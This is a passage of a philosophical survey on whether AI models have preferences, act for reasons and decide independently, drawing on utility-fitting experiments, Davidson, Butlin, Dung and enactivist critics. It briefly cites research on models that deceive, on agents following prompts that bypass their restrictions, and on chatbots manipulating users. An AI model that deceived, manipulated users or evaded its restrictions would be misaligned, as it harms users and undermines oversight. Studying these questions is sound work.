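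Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's numerical judgments about another person fit together, such as how much that person would pay for different items. If a model estimates that a woman would pay 30 dollars for an umbrella and 20 dollars for a hat, it should also estimate that she would pay 10 dollars to exchange the hat for the umbrella. Ford and colleagues measured how far the models' answers departed from the set of values that fitted them best, and concluded that no single set could faithfully summarise the answers. This counts against the idea that a model's answers come from one stable estimate of what the person wants. It is weaker evidence against models having beliefs at all, since the prices people give for themselves also depend on how they are asked.

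### Whether language models have preferences

The best-known evidence that language models have something like desires comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid striking the Earth, and presented them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which outcome it preferred. The researchers generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

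They then tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher ones. Because the choices varied from one trial to the next, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and calculated the probability of choosing x over y as:

> P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of numbers fits the model's choices well, its preferences are not coherent.

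The fit was good for the larger models. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's rankings stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or placed them among pages of software logs.

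Judging by the utilities, GPT-4o also appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues obtained such exchange rates by fitting a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives saved. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((difference in b)/a). If b differs by 0.5, the rate is about 1.6 to one when a = 1, but about 12 to one when a = 0.2. A slight preference for one country can therefore look like a shocking trade-off if the model's choices hardly respond to the number of lives.

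#### Forced choices and indifference

A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no direct way to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for. They interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference, and treating these cases as ties improved the fit. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, instead gave a model an explicit option to express indifference. With this option, the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate.

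The same critics put 180 survey questions about values to five leading models of the time. They changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. All five models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. This doesn't strictly contradict the stable rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found. Hardly any rewording will make a model prefer an asteroid strike to a kayak, and clear preferences like this can keep two rankings similar even when many of the close ones reverse.

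Newer models also often give neutral answers when they have the option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. "Depends" can be a sensible reply to a hard moral question, so a neutral answer doesn't prove that a model has no preference. But these figures suggest that forced choices make many models look more decided than they are.

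#### From choices to behaviour

Even a coherent ranking might only be a pattern in how a model answers questions about rankings. A desire should also influence what its owner does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences have this influence in seven more recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with religions, animal species, countries and political policies, and again found coherent rankings. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking.

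They then had the models write essays, summaries for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two texts against each other without knowing what the prompts had promised. If the preferences worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often.

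Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether other prompt changes affected the quality of the work. The table shows the share of comparisons won by the first of each pair, excluding ties.

| Prompts compared | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no such urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
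| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) against "a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference to the quality of their work, even though the models could clearly do better when a prompt urged them to. A promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay.

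A good translator does not translate worse because the proceeds go to her second-favourite charity, but most people who care about a cause would make some extra effort for a thousand lives if they had effort to spare, and the models evidently had some to spare. A model might also treat the sponsor as fictional, though this is less likely because the promise of a harmful outcome did lower the quality of the work, as the last row of the table shows. However, Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop in quality could be a trained reaction to harmful content rather than a response to the stakes. They did not test the most advanced models, and they allow that preferences might influence behaviour in settings they didn't try.

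Other behaviour does seem to follow the rankings. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Together with the open questions in *Utility Engineering*, this suggests that the preferences carry over to other situations in which a model recommends, chooses or declines something, but they don't seem to work as general motives the way a person's ambitions or loyalties do.

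This matters for List's test, because an intentional explanation has to include the right goal. The instruction to write an excellent essay helps us predict how well a model will write it, but the model's ranking of countries does not. Likewise, we predict the next step of the agent searching the shop's code from the task the programmer gave it. If the programmer gave the same model a different task, we would ascribe a different goal to it.

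## Acting for reasons, and degrees of agency

A belief and a goal can help us predict what an AI agent will do next even if neither causes it to act. Philosophers of action care about the difference between predicting an action and causing it because people often have one reason for doing something but do it for another. Suppose a man visits his grandmother, knowing that she is lonely and that she is about to rewrite her will. Anyone could have predicted this from either piece of knowledge, but our opinion of him depends on which one led him to visit.

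### The standard theory of action

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe explained when someone accepts her question "Why?" and when he rejects it. A man at a pump who is asked why he is moving the handle up and down accepts the question if he says that he is filling the tank of the house. He rejects it if he says that he didn't know he was doing it, or that his arm moved by itself. He still accepts it if he says "No particular reason", just as "none" is a proper answer when he is asked how much money he has in his pocket. He may also accept the question for one description of what he is doing and reject it for another. He fills the tank intentionally, but if he hasn't noticed that the pump squeaks, he doesn't make the noise intentionally.

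The question alone is a poor test for a language model, which will produce a reason for almost anything when a user asks. We also need to know whether that reason is the true one. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that a want and a belief are someone's true reason for an act only if they caused it. They also justify the act, but only in the limited sense that they show what the person saw in it, as a burglar's reasons justify breaking a window. Without causation, Davidson argued, we couldn't distinguish a grandson who visits out of kindness from one who visits for the money, since each may have both reasons.

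Ten years later, Davidson described a case in which a want and a belief cause the act they would justify, but the person doesn't act for that reason. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hand opens. His want and his belief caused the hand to open, but he didn't let go intentionally.

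The want and the belief must therefore cause the act in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what that way is. Many philosophers since have suggested that the reason must guide the movement as it happens. A climber who was letting go on purpose would shake the rope loose if it caught on his glove, but the unnerved climber would not.

### The same test for an AI agent

An AI agent could have a similar accident. Suppose a user asks it to free up space on a full disk. It finds that deleting the old backups would do this, and weighs the benefit against the risk in a passage so long that it crashes the harness. The crash wipes the folder that holds the backups. The goal and the information caused the deletion, and they make it look sensible, but the agent didn't delete the backups for that reason.

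To show that an agent had acted for a reason, researchers would have to:

1. find a state in the system that carries the relevant information;
2. find another that works as the goal;
3. change each of them and check that the action changes to match;
4. block the first means and check whether the agent looks for another.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports experiments in which language models navigated grid worlds described in text. The experiments separately measured what a model took the situation to be, how highly it valued each action, and which action it preferred at each point in its reasoning. Around the point where a model committed to an action, its preference sharpened and it reported less uncertainty. But individual changes in belief didn't consistently explain the shifts in preference. Some failures seemed to occur because the model had the information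 it needed but didn't act on it.

The researchers also transplanted the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act. Its action followed the transplanted reasoning. This is evidence that the written reasoning helps to produce the action and isn't just added afterwards, although a model could also pass this test by copying a move that the text already named. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity during the reasoning, they gained only limited control over the action. So the third step works for the text as a whole, but nobody has yet isolated a single belief in such an agent and reliably changed its actions by changing that belief.

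*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies Davidson's distinction to experiments on models that deceive. It requires causal evidence that the objective we ascribe to a model organises its behaviour, and holds that some experiments can supply it. Whether the objective is also the model's own is a further question, and according to the paper, no known experiment settles it.

### Behaviour that a system has learned

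The philosopher Fred Dretske put a condition on the causal route itself. The system must have learned the connection between its internal state and its behaviour, and must have learned it because of what the state indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. On Dretske's account, its pecking is an action if:

- the bird's visual system enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view;
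- the bird learns to peck when it is in that state;
- it learns this partly because the state goes along with red pellets.

Dretske could then say that the bird pecks because it "thinks" there is a pellet in front of it. A thermostat meets only the first condition. It has a state that correlates with the room being cold, but that state switches on the heating because an engineer wired it to do so.

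Dennett asked why learning should matter more than design or evolution. Butlin replies that without the learning condition, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. He adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designer knew. This answer relies heavily on our reluctance to call a plant an agent, and Butlin grants that a full defence of the condition needs more.

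He himself objects that Dretske's condition is too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct answer after each attempt and adjusts its settings to bring its output closer to that answer. Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and training made this pattern produce the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's condition, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything, and its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

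### Learning what will be useful later

Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning the usefulness of an output for getting good results later. Reinforcement learning has this sensitivity because the system's outputs affect its next inputs, and because it learns to increase its total reward over a whole series of steps. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action, the system corrects the estimate:

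> new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

As before, R is the reward and γ gives later rewards less weight. Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state, and α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a game offers a coin worth 2 points and a key worth nothing. Taking the coin ends the round. Taking the key leads to a door, and opening the door earns 10 points and ends the round. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every estimate start at 0.

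- In the first round the system happens to take the key and open the door. Its estimate for opening the door rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. Its estimate for the key stays at 0, because it still expected nothing from the door when it took the key.
- In the second round it takes the key again. This time the estimate for the key rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25.

The estimate for the key is now higher than the coin's 2 points, although the key itself has never earned any points. The estimate approaches 9 with more rounds. The system takes the key because of what the key makes possible, and on Butlin's view this makes the system an agent in a minimal sense.

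Some systems fail the test even though they learn from reward. A robot that only learns which of two rooms gives more reward is not an agent if its choice never affects what it faces next. A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied also fails unless it learns something for itself.

We could record every move of a trained game-playing system and use supervised learning to train a second system to copy them. Butlin counts the first system as an agent but not the copy, because the usefulness of the moves shaped how the first system learned, but affected the copy only through the recorded moves it was trained on. The first system remains an agent after its developers stop its learning, since its past learning still explains its moves.

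This makes agency depend on history, so two systems that would behave identically from now on can differ in agency. Butlin defends this result by comparing goals with biological functions. A heart's function is to pump blood because that effect explains why hearts exist, so a heart that stops pumping has failed at its function. Similarly, a history of reward sets a standard by which a system's moves succeed or fail. The comparison is plausible as an account of what a system's goal is, but it is less useful for predicting how the copy will behave, because the copy will go for the key just as reliably.

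### Searching ahead with a model

After long training, the Q-learning system stores a value of 9 for the key but no record of why. Other reinforcement learners build a model of their environment and use it to search ahead. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the reward in each state. It calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first step of the best one. In the game above, it would find that the key leads to the door and the door to 10 points, and would calculate 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it chooses.

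The difference shows when the door stops giving a reward. The searching system takes the coin in the next round if the designer enters the change in its table of rewards. The Q-learning system has no such table, and it takes the key five more times before its estimate falls below 2. Psychologists use a similar test on animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, separately make it dislike that food, and see whether it still presses. If it presses less, it was probably pressing for the food and not merely out of habit.

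Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, concludes that systems that use a model to search ahead have a kind of agency that we may reasonably call acting for reasons. They represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that this sets the standard too low. When you reach for a cup, your brain may compare the likely outcomes of different movements, using representations that you can't reflect on or become aware of. If comparing outcomes were enough, these calculations would count as acting for reasons too. Dung wants the reasons to belong to the system as a whole. On his proposal, a system acts for reasons if it can combine its beliefs with one another and with different goals, revise those beliefs in light of evidence, and reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject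 them.

Dung leaves open whether these abilities are necessary or only sufficient. If they are necessary, the dog that scratches at the cupboard may not be acting for a reason, even though it acts on something like a belief and a desire. Few of us would accept that, so reflection seems better suited as a mark of a higher degree of acting for reasons than as a minimum requirement.

### What Butlin says of language agents

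In 2022 Butlin denied that foundation models, which learn only to predict the next word of a text, are agents. During training, a model's prediction never changes the text it receives next, so the model can't learn to produce a word for the sake of what it will make possible. In use, the model receives its own words as input, which makes it look more like an agent than its training supports. But Butlin thought such models could be developed into agents. A chatbot would act instrumentally if it could predict how a user would respond, evaluate the possible states of the conversation, and choose its words accordingly.

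His later paper "The agency in language agents" deals with systems that combine a language model with memory, planning and other parts. Its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' publications, grants that such systems may not be agents at all, since they select their outputs by querying a language model. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, an unsigned set of teaching slides, summarises his verdicts:

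- A chatbot with no further training is a borderline case. The answer depends on how systematically it learns from the text in front of it.
- A chatbot that developers have also trained with rewards based on human ratings is an agent, with the reservation that the training rewards single replies and not whole conversations.
- The "generative agents" of Joon Park and colleagues are agents. These are 25 characters in a simulated town, each with a stored memory and a list of goals. One of them, given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event.
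- Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the evaluation in the next one, is clearly an agent.

A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error and tries another repair resembles Reflexion in this respect, so it should qualify as well.

According to the slides, Butlin still doubts that such agents have desires. He draws on Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has an urge to turn on every radio he comes across but sees nothing good in doing so. The urge combines with his beliefs and causes him to act, yet he seems to have no reason to. Butlin infers that a state that causes action is a desire only if it also plays a part in practical reasoning and comes from a process that tends to make the agent's desires fit together, as when frustration leads someone to give up an aim. The generative agents fail the second condition because their designers fix their goals and their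 reflection changes only their memories.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), arguing that language agents have beliefs and desires on almost every leading theory, so a sceptic has to justify any extra condition. The Radioman case is a fair reason to add one. But Butlin's condition about where desires come from may describe typical human desires rather than a requirement for all desires. A craving for sugar comes from evolution and fits badly with most of our other aims, but it is still a desire.

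### Dung's five dimensions

Dung proposes that we stop looking for a single property and describe each system by its position on five dimensions.

*Goal-directedness* begins with seeking or maintaining certain states, which even bacteria do. At a higher level, the system calculates the value of actions from the value of their outcomes, as R-Max does. *Autonomy* begins with acting without a prompt, and increases as the system relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A system that only gives a person information to act on lacks efficacy, and one that acts in a virtual world has a little. *Planning* requires the learned sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin describes, and increases with the length of the plan. *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons in Dung's demanding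 sense.

The table applies the dimensions to a thermostat, the chess program AlphaZero, and a current AI agent that writes and repairs software. The entries are illustrative and do not come from Dung or from any measurement.

| | Thermostat | AlphaZero | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | minimal: keeps a room near a set temperature | high: compares the positions its moves lead to | fairly high: tries other means when one fails |
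| Autonomy | low: starts unprompted but learns nothing | mixed: taught itself to play, but acts only within a game | mixed: works for hours, usually after a request |
| Efficacy | high, over one variable | low: affects only the board | medium: changes files and runs programs, often under supervision |
| Planning | none | high, within the game | medium: plans work over several hours and often fails |
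| Intentionality | none | no sign of it | disputed |

Dung seems right that, strictly speaking, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. AlphaZero and the coding agent can't be ranked this way, because AlphaZero plans better within its game and the coding agent affects more of the world.

The thermostat is a harder case. Dung reserves the highest level of efficacy for systems that act directly on the physical world without assistance or monitoring. A thermostat does this and a supervised coding agent doesn't, so on a literal reading the coding agent doesn't have more agency than the thermostat. The problem is probably the definition of efficacy, which leaves out how many different effects a system can bring about.

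The choice of dimensions also influences the result. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use seven: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They treat learning as a separate dimension, whereas Dung makes it part of autonomy. A coding agent whose settings stay fixed while it works would score low on learning in Chai and Railton's profile. Dung's profile would partly obscure this weakness, because its autonomy dimension also reflects how many hours the agent can work alone.

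### Whether agency needs a line

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue against what they call threshold accounts, which set conditions a thing must meet to be an agent at all. The standard theory leads to one when philosophers insist that only beings with full human-style intentions act. Symons and Abumusab ask whether infants, bonobos or dolphins would meet such conditions, and claim that threshold accounts also make it harder to address practical questions.

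One of their examples is a Tesla that crashes on autopilot. To decide how much to blame the driver, we need to separate her decisions from the software's, which we can do without claiming that the car deserves blame. They also distinguish kinds of agency. A self-driving car may steer very well but have little or no *social agency*, the ability to respond to social norms and to affect relationships and institutions. In Lisbon, people may expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance through, but this might alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. A chatbot can't steer anything, but it can exercise social agency by manipulating a user or taking someone's place at a meeting.

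A critic could answer that investigators also work out what a faulty brake contributed to a crash, and nobody calls the brake an agent. Talking about degrees of agency helps only when a system selects among options in response to its situation, so that "it braked for the cyclist and didn't register the child" is more informative than a list of sensor readings. Autopilot software meets this condition. Anti-lock brakes, another of Symons and Abumusab's examples, meet it to a much lesser degree because they release and reapply pressure according to a simple rule, though faster than any driver could.

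The more serious objection to accounts of agency in degrees is that blame and liability need a yes or a no. A judge has to find the manufacturer liable or not liable, even if the account gives its system five separate scores. But the law often sets thresholds for things that come in degrees, such as the blood alcohol limit for drivers. Legislatures can set that limit because they know which quantity matters for the rule and can measure it. With agency, they would first have to decide which dimension matters. Planning may matter for a rule about which systems need a human supervisor, while a rule about deserved blame would depend on something closer to Dung's intentionality. Accounts in degrees leave this decision open, and a threshold set for one purpose can be wrong for another.

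Both accounts leave room for a threshold. Symons and Abumusab take no position on whether *moral* agency has one, and Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a threshold for artificial agents. They require that a system's history, adaptable repertoire of behaviour and environment always influence both its actions and its goals, and that its actions and goals influence these in turn. A coding agent's notes and test results clearly influence its actions, but it is harder to say that they influence its goals when the programmer's request stays the same throughout.

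### Sceptics about AI action

The forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* objects that researchers in reinforcement learning call whatever they have trained an "agent", and so assume an answer to the question of which training methods produce agents. It recommends the neutral word "policy". This is good advice for anyone still investigating the question, but it is not evidence against Butlin, who argues for using the word "agent".

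Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that we shouldn't treat language-model agents as normal agents, which can keep to coherent goals across contexts. These systems inherit their models' tendencies to state falsehoods as fact, behave unpredictably, and follow prompts that bypass their restrictions. Perrier and Bennett argue that external memory and tools don't fix these faults. Their argument better supports giving these systems a low score for coherence than denying that they are agents. People who are drunk or badly distracted also lose track of their goals, but we still say they act.

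Another doubt is that a language model only imitates the people who wrote its training text, so any reasons behind its words are theirs. Butlin's case of the copied game player supports this doubt for models that have learned only to predict text. The doubt applies less well to many current AI agents, which their developers have also rewarded for succeeding at tasks. These agents have learned some of their behaviour because it worked, whether or not anyone in the training text behaved that way.

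The most far-reaching denial comes from philosophers who tie action to consciousness. Symons and Abumusab discuss Kenneth Himma, whose argument runs roughly as follows:

> A system acts only if its own intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, cause what it does.
> Only conscious beings have such states.
> So an AI system that is not conscious does not act.

Carissa Véliz also treats consciousness as necessary, at least for moral agency, and points out that a tornado operates without human help but is not an agent. Her example shows that independence from people is not enough for agency. But a tornado has no goal that it would pursue by other means if something blocked its path, so the example does not show that a system with such a goal would need consciousness to be an agent.

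The second premise of Himma's argument is the disputed one. An experienced driver can change gear for a good reason without being aware of it, which suggests that a reason can guide behaviour unconsciously. Himma could reply that the driver is a conscious being, and that her unconscious reasons count only because she could bring them to mind. Dung separates agency from consciousness mainly because consciousness is so hard to investigate that including it would make every judgment about agency equally uncertain. That is a reason to define "agency" as he does, but it doesn't show that Himma is wrong. Dung accepts that intentional action might turn out to require conscious experience.

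## Whether an AI agent decides independently

When people say that an AI agent "decided on its own" to do something, they may mean that nobody was supervising it, that its goals did not come from its designer, or that earlier causes had not already fixed what it would do. Any of these can be true without the others. A guard alone in a warehouse at night works without supervision, but for his employer's purposes. An apprentice who chose her trade against her parents' wishes may still have an instructor watching everything she does. Even if earlier causes fix what both of them do, it still matters to the employer whether anyone was supervising the guard.

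### Working without supervision

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, separates two things that engineers call autonomy. The first is running without human intervention, which a chatbot with a fixed list of replies can do for years. The second, more demanding kind is pursuing goals, and perhaps setting some, in changing circumstances. Her example of the second is a program that monitors its users' mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when the information is ambiguous, it assumes the higher risk of self-harm and advises the user to seek help.

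Present AI agents can work without supervision, some for hours, but this shows more about their arrangement with people than about the agents themselves. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, observe that published levels of AI autonomy depend on how much control a human keeps over the system. If a programmer changes a setting so that her coding agent must ask before it runs each command, the agent drops to a lower level, although the model works as before. They conclude that autonomy isn't a property of a single system. That seems right for freedom from supervision, but whether a system can revise its own goals depends much more on the system itself.

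In 2018 the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that we shouldn't regard automated cars and weapons as acting on their own. He granted them a significant kind of agency, but as junior partners in a collaboration where humans start, supervise and manage what the machines do. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* applies this view to language models. A user writes the prompt, checks the answer and asks for corrections, so on this view the text is a joint product and the model is a dependent part of a larger agent that includes the user.

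This describes a conversation with a chatbot well. It is less accurate for an agent that works all afternoon while its user reads only the final report, because the user contributes nothing to most of the steps. Nyholm's view can still hold if we distinguish authority from supervision. A shop owner is still in charge of her shop while she sleeps, but her assistant, who remains under her authority, decides many things during that time. An AI agent can therefore also decide things while under human authority.

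List claims only that an AI system can make choices while it is active, which is compatible with the common observation that such systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. He compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that patrols a coastline for a long period and responds to threats that nobody defined beforehand. The initial prompt would explain very little of what that drone does. Similarly, firefighters wait for an alarm but decide for themselves how to enter the building.

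### Whose goals they are

Popa accepts that AI systems can have a kind of agency, though not moral agency. She argues that human goals are part of what this agency consists in:

An AI system is autonomous in the demanding sense only if it pursues goals. People set those goals when they design and train the system, so its agency depends on human goals.

The mental-health program shows why Popa thinks we can't leave the designers out. Its tendency to overestimate risk makes sense only if we know that its designers wanted more people to seek help. Popa allows that a system may set goals for itself, but she treats these as sub-goals that serve the goals in its design. She says the same of artificial life forms that reproduce, because scientists might build them that way to avoid making every generation by hand. An animal's survival and reproduction, by contrast, don't serve a researcher's goals.

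Van Lier instead starts from the requirement that things can be "up to" an agent. She objects to a broad definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, on which anything that changes its environment is an agent. They say this covers both a man called Jan and an earthquake. She replies that both cause changes, but only Jan seems to have some control over which ones.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil illustrate the requirement with a cat. It is up to the cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. Similarly, it isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores, or to the program AlphaFold whether it predicts the shapes of proteins. The answer is less clear for self-driving laboratories, where an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robot carry them out. Van Lier leaves open whether this is autonomy or just automation at a higher level, since people settled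 in advance how the system does this work.

An agent need not choose its original goals. According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, every autonomous system starts with goals that a designer or, metaphorically, nature gave it, but only agents develop new goals from their own experience. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open any object it comes across.

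Popa could call the monkey's new goal a sub-goal of finding food. We can test this by checking whether the new goal survives when it stops serving the old one. If a monkey keeps pounding objects with nothing edible in them, its search for food explains only how it acquired the new goal. The intermediate aims of a typical coding agent don't pass this test. The agent looks for a file to find the fault, and stops looking once it has found the fault or the run ends. Its aims are up to it to the extent that it picks them from the alternatives, but they depend on the programmer's request for as long as they last.

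### Whether upbringing and charters are a fair comparison

Defenders of AI agency can reply that hunger is not the only goal we have without choosing it. Parents and teachers gave most of us our manners and many of us a religion. Founders write a company's purpose into its charter, and its directors pursue it. If goals from outside could never become one's own, people and companies would have no goals of their own either. So the fact that someone else supplied a system's goal does not by itself show that the system decided nothing.

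A designer's purpose explains why an agent has a goal, but the agent can still make decisions in pursuing it. Popa's contrast with animals suggests that the purpose matters, because designers supply goals for purposes of their own and nature has no purposes. But some parents have had a child so that somebody would take over the farm, and raised her to want that, and she still decides what to plant. Founders also usually design a company for their own profit, and the company can still make decisions.

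As the example of fasting suggested, a difference is more likely to lie in the ability to revise a goal. The farmer's daughter may come to doubt that she wants to farm, and sell the land. A company can amend its charter, although it usually needs a shareholder vote. An AI agent can write a persuasive criticism of its instructions, but this ordinarily doesn't change the settings its next run starts from.

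*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) makes this difference more precise. Theories of personal autonomy commonly require that a person's values be authentic, meaning that they don't come from manipulation or oppression, and that the person be competent to examine and change them. Some philosophers add that reflection alone isn't enough. A woman raised to believe that her opinions don't count may endorse this belief after careful thought, and we may still doubt that it is hers. Formosa and colleagues say that current AI systems resemble people formed by "strong oppressive socialization", because developers impose their values through training and the systems cannot critically revise them.

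The comparison weakens the reply from upbringing by showing that upbringing doesn't always give people values of their own. But it doesn't show that AI systems decide nothing. The woman in the example decides whom to visit and whether to tell a lie, and denying this would insult her further. She lacks the full autonomy of someone who can question the values behind her decisions.

Formosa and colleagues go further and deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, partly because these systems work within objectives that others have programmed. This is harder to defend, because their own example of basic agency is a bacterium, which didn't choose its objective and can't revise it. They need some other difference between bacteria and AI systems, perhaps that a bacterium's goal is its own survival.

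### What a bacterium has that a language model lacks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, develop this difference into an argument. They belong to the enactive school, which explains minds by the activity of living bodies that keep themselves going in an environment. Drawing on earlier work by Barandiaran and others, they set three conditions for agency:

- individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings;
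- normativity: what counts as good or bad for the system follows from what it needs to keep going;
- interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with the environment and adjusts them by its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all of these conditions. Its metabolism makes its parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it would fall apart without food, sugar is good for it and certain chemicals are bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. It also does the swimming itself. This last condition is needed because an activity can serve someone's own norms without that person being its source, as when a nurse cares for a patient.

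The conditions apply to habits as well as to metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that sustains itself through action. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right, and doing so helps her remain a philosopher.

They argue that language models clearly fail the first two conditions. People build a model and keep its computers running, and the model's own activity contributes nothing to this. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text, the operations that transform it, and the hardware, which works the same way regardless of the text. The model's norms for success come from a loss function that its developers chose, and it is in no danger if it does badly.

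A language model partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. It needs a prompt to start, but each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and added memory and tools give it more influence over what comes next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves himself. They conclude that a language model is an automaton, a kind of "library-that-talks". It carries out complicated operations without supervision but cannot define its own identity or norms.

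They say that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it, but coding agents can now find their own mistakes by testing their repairs. Their objection about norms still applies, because the standard for a successful repair comes from the test rather than the agent, and the agent loses nothing if it never succeeds.

A critic can reject the conditions themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that language models comfortably qualify as agents for anyone who defines mental properties by what a system's internal states do with information. It is also not obvious why making decisions should require looking after oneself. If a machine met all of a woman's bodily needs, so that nothing she did could endanger her, she could still decide to spend the afternoon on a chess problem. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably answer that her habits sustain an identity even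 if her body needs no help. But if habits are enough, an AI agent with a lasting memory might also sustain habits, and whether it met the conditions would become a matter of degree.

A critic who rejects the conditions, though, needs another way to settle where an agent ends and what its goals are. These are two of the matters that Abel and colleagues thought an observer must settle, and the conditions settle them without one. Butlin's account offers an alternative for goals, since on his account a system gets its goals from a history of learning from reward. On where an agent ends, List says only that free will belongs to the whole choice-making system and not to the computer it runs on, just as we ascribe it to a person and not to her brain.

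The critic also has to accept that something can make decisions even if no outcome is better or worse for it. I can decide where to put a comma with little at stake, but I have something at stake in most of what I do. The critic's position is easy to accept if "deciding" only means selecting an action in light of goals and information, but much harder to accept for anyone who thinks a decision involves caring how things turn out.

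### Fixed causes and open choices

A program that follows fixed rules may seem unable to decide anything, because its present state already settles what it will do next. List's account of free will is an attempt to answer this worry. He holds that something has free will if it meets three conditions:

- intentional agency, in the sense already described;
- alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it;
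- causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

We use the explanatory test described earlier to decide whether a system meets these conditions. List thinks that suitably organised companies arguably meet them too, but a sleepwalker does not.

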